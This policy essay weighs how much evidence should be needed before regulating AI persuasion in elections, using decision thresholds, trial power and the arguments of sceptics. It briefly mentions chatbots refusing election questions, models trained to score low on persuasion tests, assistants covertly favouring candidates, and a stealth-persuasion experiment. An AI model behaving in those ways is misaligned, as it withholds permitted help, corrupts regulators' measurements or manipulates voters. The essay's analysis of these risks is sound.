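The repeat election in May 2025 does not show how people would have voted without the TikTok campaign, because the authorities had barred Georgescu from running and the annulment had angered many voters.

Shortly after the annulment, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether TikTok had properly assessed and limited the risks to elections. Investigators can establish this without knowing how anybody voted.

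### Which standards can be met

The rules fall into four groups according to what someone has to show, although several combine more than one:

| What must be shown | Examples | Whether anyone can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | EU advertising labels; the fine for the Biden calls | Usually, if investigators can identify who was responsible |
| Capability | Google DeepMind's manipulation level; the tiers under the EU code | Yes, with hundreds or thousands of participants and a numerical threshold |
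| Foreseeable risk | The Digital Services Act | Yes, but almost any plausible risk qualifies |
| Measured effect | *Brown*; Romania's election law, if read strictly | For large effects in a trial planned in advance, but rarely for a close election |

The AI Act's ban belongs partly in the first row and partly in the third because it requires both a manipulative technique and at least a likelihood of harm. The FTC's test is similar. An experiment can measure the capability in the first part of Google DeepMind's rule, but not the severe harm forecast in the second part.

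When a rule depends on effects as small as the margin in a very close election, who has to provide the proof mostly determines the outcome. A law that applied only after AI persuasion had demonstrably changed an election as close as Arizona's in 2020 would probably never apply, because a trial large enough to detect such a small effect would have needed more people than voted there. Companies would find it about as hard to satisfy a law that let them release a persuasive model only after proving that its effect was too small to reverse such a result.

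## How much evidence policy should require

Waiting for proof is itself a policy choice, because companies and campaigns keep using AI to persuade people in the meantime. A government can err by restricting harmless speech or by failing to prevent real harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between these risks. Requiring more evidence makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so how much to require depends on how bad each mistake would be.

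### A rule for deciding

Let p be the probability that the harm is real, C the loss from acting needlessly, and L the loss from failing to act when the harm is real. The expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × C, and the expected loss from doing nothing is p × L. Acting is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If acting when there is no harm is as bad as failing to act when there is, the government should act when harm is more likely than not. If failing to act is nine times as bad, the government should act when the probability of harm is above 10%.

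L is usually smaller than the total harm, because few rules prevent all of it and even a necessary rule has costs. If a rule costs the same whether or not the harm is real, then C + L equals the harm it would prevent, and the threshold is simply

cost of the rule / harm it would prevent

Suppose that campaign chatbots, if they are harmful, do 10 units of damage in an election. One option is a duty to disclose what a chatbot is trying to persuade people of. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, disclosing a chatbot's intent and instructions halved its effect, so suppose the duty prevents 5 units of damage and causes 0.5 units itself. C is then 0.5, L is 4.5, and the threshold is 10%. Part of the damage caused by the duty would fall on honest campaigns, since people in the experiment who saw the disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties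 against it.

A ban on campaign chatbots would prevent all 10 units of harm, but it would also stop voters from questioning a candidate's chatbot about policy. If that loss equals 4 units, C is 4, L is 6, and the threshold for choosing a ban over doing nothing is 40%. Compared with disclosure, the ban prevents 5 more units of harm but its drawbacks are 3.5 units greater, so the threshold for choosing it over disclosure is 3.5/5, or 70%. A government that considers harm 50% likely should therefore require disclosure but not ban the chatbots.

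However likely a harm is, it doesn't justify a rule that wouldn't prevent it. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a label and ruled out an effect on persuasion of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People may still have a right to know what they are talking to, which could justify the requirement regardless of how persuasive the chatbot is.

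The rule also requires the probability of *harm*, which may be much lower than the probability of an effect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An assistant that changed many votes by giving accurate information might do no harm.

### What a weak trial can teach

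Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has an effect of a certain size. Researchers run a trial with a 5% false-positive rate and only 20% power, and find nothing. The trial would have missed a real effect 80% of the time, and it would have found nothing 95% of the time if there were no effect. The probability that the effect exists is now

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 46%

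The same calculation gives the other cases:

| Power of the trial | Belief after a null result | Belief after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

After the weak trial's null result, the regulator has almost as much reason to require disclosure as before. A null result from the strong trial lowers the regulator's belief to 9.5%, just below the threshold for requiring disclosure. It would take 13 null results in a row from weak trials to lower it that far, and together those trials would need about as many participants as the strong one.

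A trial that finds no effect can be strong evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. A trial with 90% power to detect an effect of one percentage point has only about 11% power to detect an effect of 0.15 points, which would have been enough to reverse Arizona's result in 2020. If the trial finds nothing, someone who thought the larger effect was 50% likely should lower that to 10%, but someone who thought the smaller effect was 50% likely should lower it only to 48%.

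A positive result from the weak trial raises the belief to 80%, enough to justify the ban in the example. But that result will probably overstate the size of the effect. With 20% power, every significant estimate is at least twice the true effect, and the average is 2.7 times the true effect. With 90% power, significant estimates are only about 7% too large on average.

Exaggeration matters because the threshold for choosing the ban over doing nothing depends on how much harm the ban would prevent. If a regulator accepted the weak trial's average estimate, it would expect the ban to prevent 27 units of damage instead of 10, and the threshold would appear to be 15% when it was really 40%. The weak trial is a reasonable basis for running a bigger one, but its estimate is a poor guide to how severe a rule should be.

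The example also shows what a better trial is worth. Without a trial, requiring disclosure has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 2 units. If the government waits for the strong trial, bans the chatbots after a positive result and does nothing after a null one, the expected benefit is 2.6 units. The strong trial is therefore worth up to 0.6 units, or 6% of the potential damage, if no harm occurs while it runs. The weak trial is worth only 0.06 units, because the government would usually require disclosure anyway.

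These figures assume a starting belief of 50%, but people disagree about that too. After the weak trial's null result, a sceptic who started at 10% would be at 9%, and somebody who started at 90% would be at 88%. Even after the strong trial's null result, the sceptic would be at 1% and the other person at 49%, so they could still disagree about a disclosure duty even if they interpreted the data in the same way.

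### The argument over evidence-based policy

Politicians and investors often oppose AI rules by arguing that nobody has yet shown the harm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that demanding too much proof favours inaction. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and companies choose what to disclose, so a government that relies on existing evidence will neglect some harms, however serious they are. For years, the tobacco industry called for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

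The analogy with smoking is imperfect. When a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that the evidence on smoking did not yet justify action, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. No comparable finding exists for AI persuasion and elections.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including requirements for independent risk assessments, incident reports and regular reports on a system's uses and impacts after release. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU fully required the regular post-release reports.

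They contrast their view with a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wanted a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy". The two positions are closer than this suggests, because Bommasani and others have since argued that policy should itself generate evidence, for example by requiring companies to disclose more and by protecting outside researchers from legal threats. They also suggest deciding in advance how a government will respond to particular findings, so that people who expect different findings can still agree on the responses.

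Process rules have a low C in the decision rule. They may prevent little harm directly, but they improve later decisions, as the strong trial did in the example. Casper and colleagues argue that the burden on large developers would be small because these companies have already promised to do much of what the rules require. They answer the objection that reporting duties lead to harsher rules by arguing that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the reports that harsher rules were necessary.

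A more serious objection is that companies may gain influence by supplying the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decision by overwhelming the regulator with technical material. A regulator with five staff may learn less from a thousand-page report than from one well-designed trial.

### What the sceptics concede

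Sceptics argue that fears of AI persuasion go far beyond the evidence. *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay's 2025 review of recent elections, points out that AI was rare even in misleading content. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated material. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the 2024 elections.

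Those figures are less reassuring in 2026. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites an estimate that advertisers spent nearly $80 million on broadcasting AI advertisements in this US election cycle. Simon and Altay also argue that if AI had swayed voters en masse, it would have left clear traces, such as discrepancies in the polls. They acknowledge that this argument rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

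Simon and Altay (2025), in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, warn that alarm can itself do harm. Sweeping rules could restrict political speech, attention to AI could distract from voter intimidation or unfair electoral systems, and people who constantly hear that AI is manipulating elections may stop trusting the results. But they accept that overreacting may, on average, do less harm than underreacting in the long run. In the decision rule, that makes C smaller than L and puts the threshold below 50%. A sceptic who accepts this can still oppose a particular rule, but not merely because harm is less likely than not.

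By 2026 most sceptics accepted that AI can persuade people in experiments but doubted that this mattered much elsewhere. Simon argues that getting people's attention is the real difficulty. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) places AI's overall persuasive ability between a typical person's and a typical professional's, largely because its real-world impact seems so small. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, it should be visible by now.

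The absence of visible effects is stronger evidence when observers would have been likely to notice them. If AI had shifted an election by a few tenths of a point, outside observers would probably have had well below a 20% chance of detecting it. Their failure to see such a shift is therefore even weaker evidence than the weak trial's null result. The absence of visible effects is much better evidence against claims that AI can talk nearly anyone into anything.

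A field experiment gives the sceptics stronger support. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

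This result should considerably reduce the fear that an assistant could secretly change its users' views as much as a dedicated conversation does, but it can't show whether a small effect exists. With about 1,050 people in each group and a good adjustment for earlier opinions, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.08 standard deviations or more. Even a one-percentage-point effect on a whole electorate's votes would be several times what was needed to reverse Arizona's result, although no single assistant reaches every voter and policy opinions may be easier to change than votes.

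Other evidence on how people use chatbots supports the same conclusion. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that political questions made up 5–18% of queries in two data sets, and that people asked for facts much more often than for judgments such as whom to vote for. This makes open persuasion less likely but the accuracy of the facts more important.

### Stricter evidence for more intrusive rules

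Since the threshold depends on cost, a government can require more evidence for rules that restrict people more. One possible scale for AI persuasion is:

| Measure | Evidence that would be enough | Who pays if it proves unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Records and reports on political use | Many people use the system | The company |
| Disclosure of persuasive intent | Experiments show that such systems persuade and that disclosure reduces the effect | Campaigns, including honest ones |
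| A compulsory trial | High reach and a large effect in tests | The company and the users in the trial |
| A temporary limit on one feature | An audit or trial finds probable harm | Users, and campaigns that rely on the feature |
| A lasting ban | Strong evidence of serious harm that milder rules cannot prevent | Speakers and their audiences |

Proportionality is already a binding principle of EU law. It requires regulators to fit their actions to their goals, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that the evidence required should depend on how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it, whether it is reversible and what the alternatives are. It also recommends setting the standard before testing where possible, which makes it harder for either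 side to change it after seeing the result.

Reversibility doesn't clearly favour either restricting AI persuasion before an election or waiting for stronger evidence. A result changed by manipulation is hard to undo, but a candidate who was wrongly blocked from campaigning for a month can't make up for it after the vote either.

The drawback of moving up this scale gradually is delay. If the harm is real, people continue to suffer it while the government tries milder measures. A company can prolong the delay by disputing whether the evidence is good enough for the next step.

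### Rules about conduct

A rule against deception, like many existing laws, doesn't require anyone to measure an effect. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, political scientist Lisa Argyle considers persuasive fabrications a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic government. A government that shares this view could punish a campaign simply for instructing its chatbot to lie.

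Voting information is another good subject for such a rule because outsiders can check its accuracy. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who found that chatbots answered most questions about the logistics of voting correctly about 92–95% of the time. They were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. A state could set a minimum accuracy for each language. But companies might respond by making their chatbots refuse election questions, as some models already do, and voters would then lose a source that is usually right.

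Harm can also occur without anyone breaking a rule about conduct. An assistant might favour one candidate without being told to, or a campaign might gain an unfair advantage by spending more. Covert operators will ignore a disclosure duty, so a poorly enforced one will mostly burden campaigns that were already honest.

### Triggers based on reach and capability

A government could instead apply a duty automatically once a system is both popular and persuasive. A simple trigger multiplies the two:

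share of voters who discuss politics with the system × its effect in a standard test

If 8% of voters consult an assistant that moves opinion by 5 points in a test, its immediate effect on average opinion among all voters is at most roughly 0.4 points. This limit assumes that every conversation is as persuasive as those in the test. For an equally persuasive chatbot that talks with 0.1% of voters, the limit is 0.005 points, and a regulator could reasonably leave that chatbot alone.

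The trigger will often be wrong. Kalla found a tenfold difference between stealth and open persuasion, so a test with an open conversation could greatly overstate the effect of ordinary use. Casper and colleagues defend a similarly crude trigger, the computing power used to train a model, arguing that a mistake means only some unnecessary paperwork. This argument justifies using a crude trigger for reporting duties, but not for bans.

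Most of the cost falls on large companies, which can best afford it. But a trigger for individual systems can miss their combined effect. If forty campaigns each had a potential effect of 0.01 points and all favoured the same side, together they could move as many votes as the assistant in the example, even though each might fall below the trigger. Companies that learn exactly what the test measures may also train their models to do badly on it without making them less persuasive elsewhere.

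### Temporary rules with required trials

A temporary rule can limit possible harm while researchers find out whether the harm is real. For example, a legislature might stop AI assistants from recommending candidates for one election, except in a trial that compares users who get recommendations with users who don't. AI companies would pay for the trial, and many voters would temporarily lose a feature they might want.

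The most important detail is what happens to the rule if the trial is inconclusive. If the rule expires, a company that dislikes it has a reason to run a weak trial, but if it continues, a government that likes it has a reason to make a good trial difficult. The law should therefore specify in advance how precise the trial must be. To show that an effect is smaller than one percentage point, for instance, researchers need about 55,000 survey answers in each group. The rule could expire if the company provides a trial that meets the standard and doesn't find harm, and continue otherwise.

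No affordable trial can establish that an effect is smaller than 0.15 points, so a legislature that requires such proof before lifting a rule has effectively made the rule permanent. It should say so and justify the rule on other grounds.

### Putting the duty on whoever holds the data

Outsiders often can't prove harm because the company they suspect holds the evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) found that many lawsuits over AI fail before trial for this reason. The person suing needs clear evidence to get the company's records, but needs the records to find that evidence. Companies also have a reason not to look for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that written concerns about a product may later help someone sue them.

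*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) reviews several proposals to shift the burden of proof to AI providers, all of which assume that providers know more about their models than regulators do. It shows mathematically that shifting the burden can work for some regulations but not for others. *Regulating AI* (2026) discusses the precautionary principle, which would require a technology's promoters to show that its benefits justify its use.

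Requiring companies to produce evidence about persuasion makes more sense than requiring them to prove it harmless. A company can run a holdout trial and publish the result, even if the trial can't rule out every effect that would matter in a close election. The company would have to pay for surveys, and its users might give up some privacy. A small company might have too few users for an informative trial, so regulators could exempt small companies or let them pool their data.

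### When nobody can disprove the harm

If a government can restrict speech because of an effect too small to measure, its opponents can't prove the restriction wrong. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* observes that predictions of disaster before the 2024 US election rested on very little evidence. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* warns that such fear could lead to policies that limit free expression, and quotes a European commissioner who compared political deepfakes to an atomic bomb. A government facing a difficult election could use the same language about its rivals' advertisements.

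The decision rule can include the risk that officials will abuse a policy. Suppose that a power to remove harmful AI messages would prevent 10 units of harm and cause 1 if officials used it properly. The threshold would then be 10%. If there is also a 10% chance that officials will use the power against their opponents, causing another 30 units of harm, the expected harm from the policy is 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4, and the threshold rises to 40%. Opposition parties and their voters would suffer most of the additional harm.

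Some safeguards reduce the chance of abuse without measuring persuasion. A law can define the banned conduct narrowly, apply equally to the government's own messages, and let a court review each removal within days. It can also require officials to state, before restricting anything, what evidence would lead them to lift the restriction.
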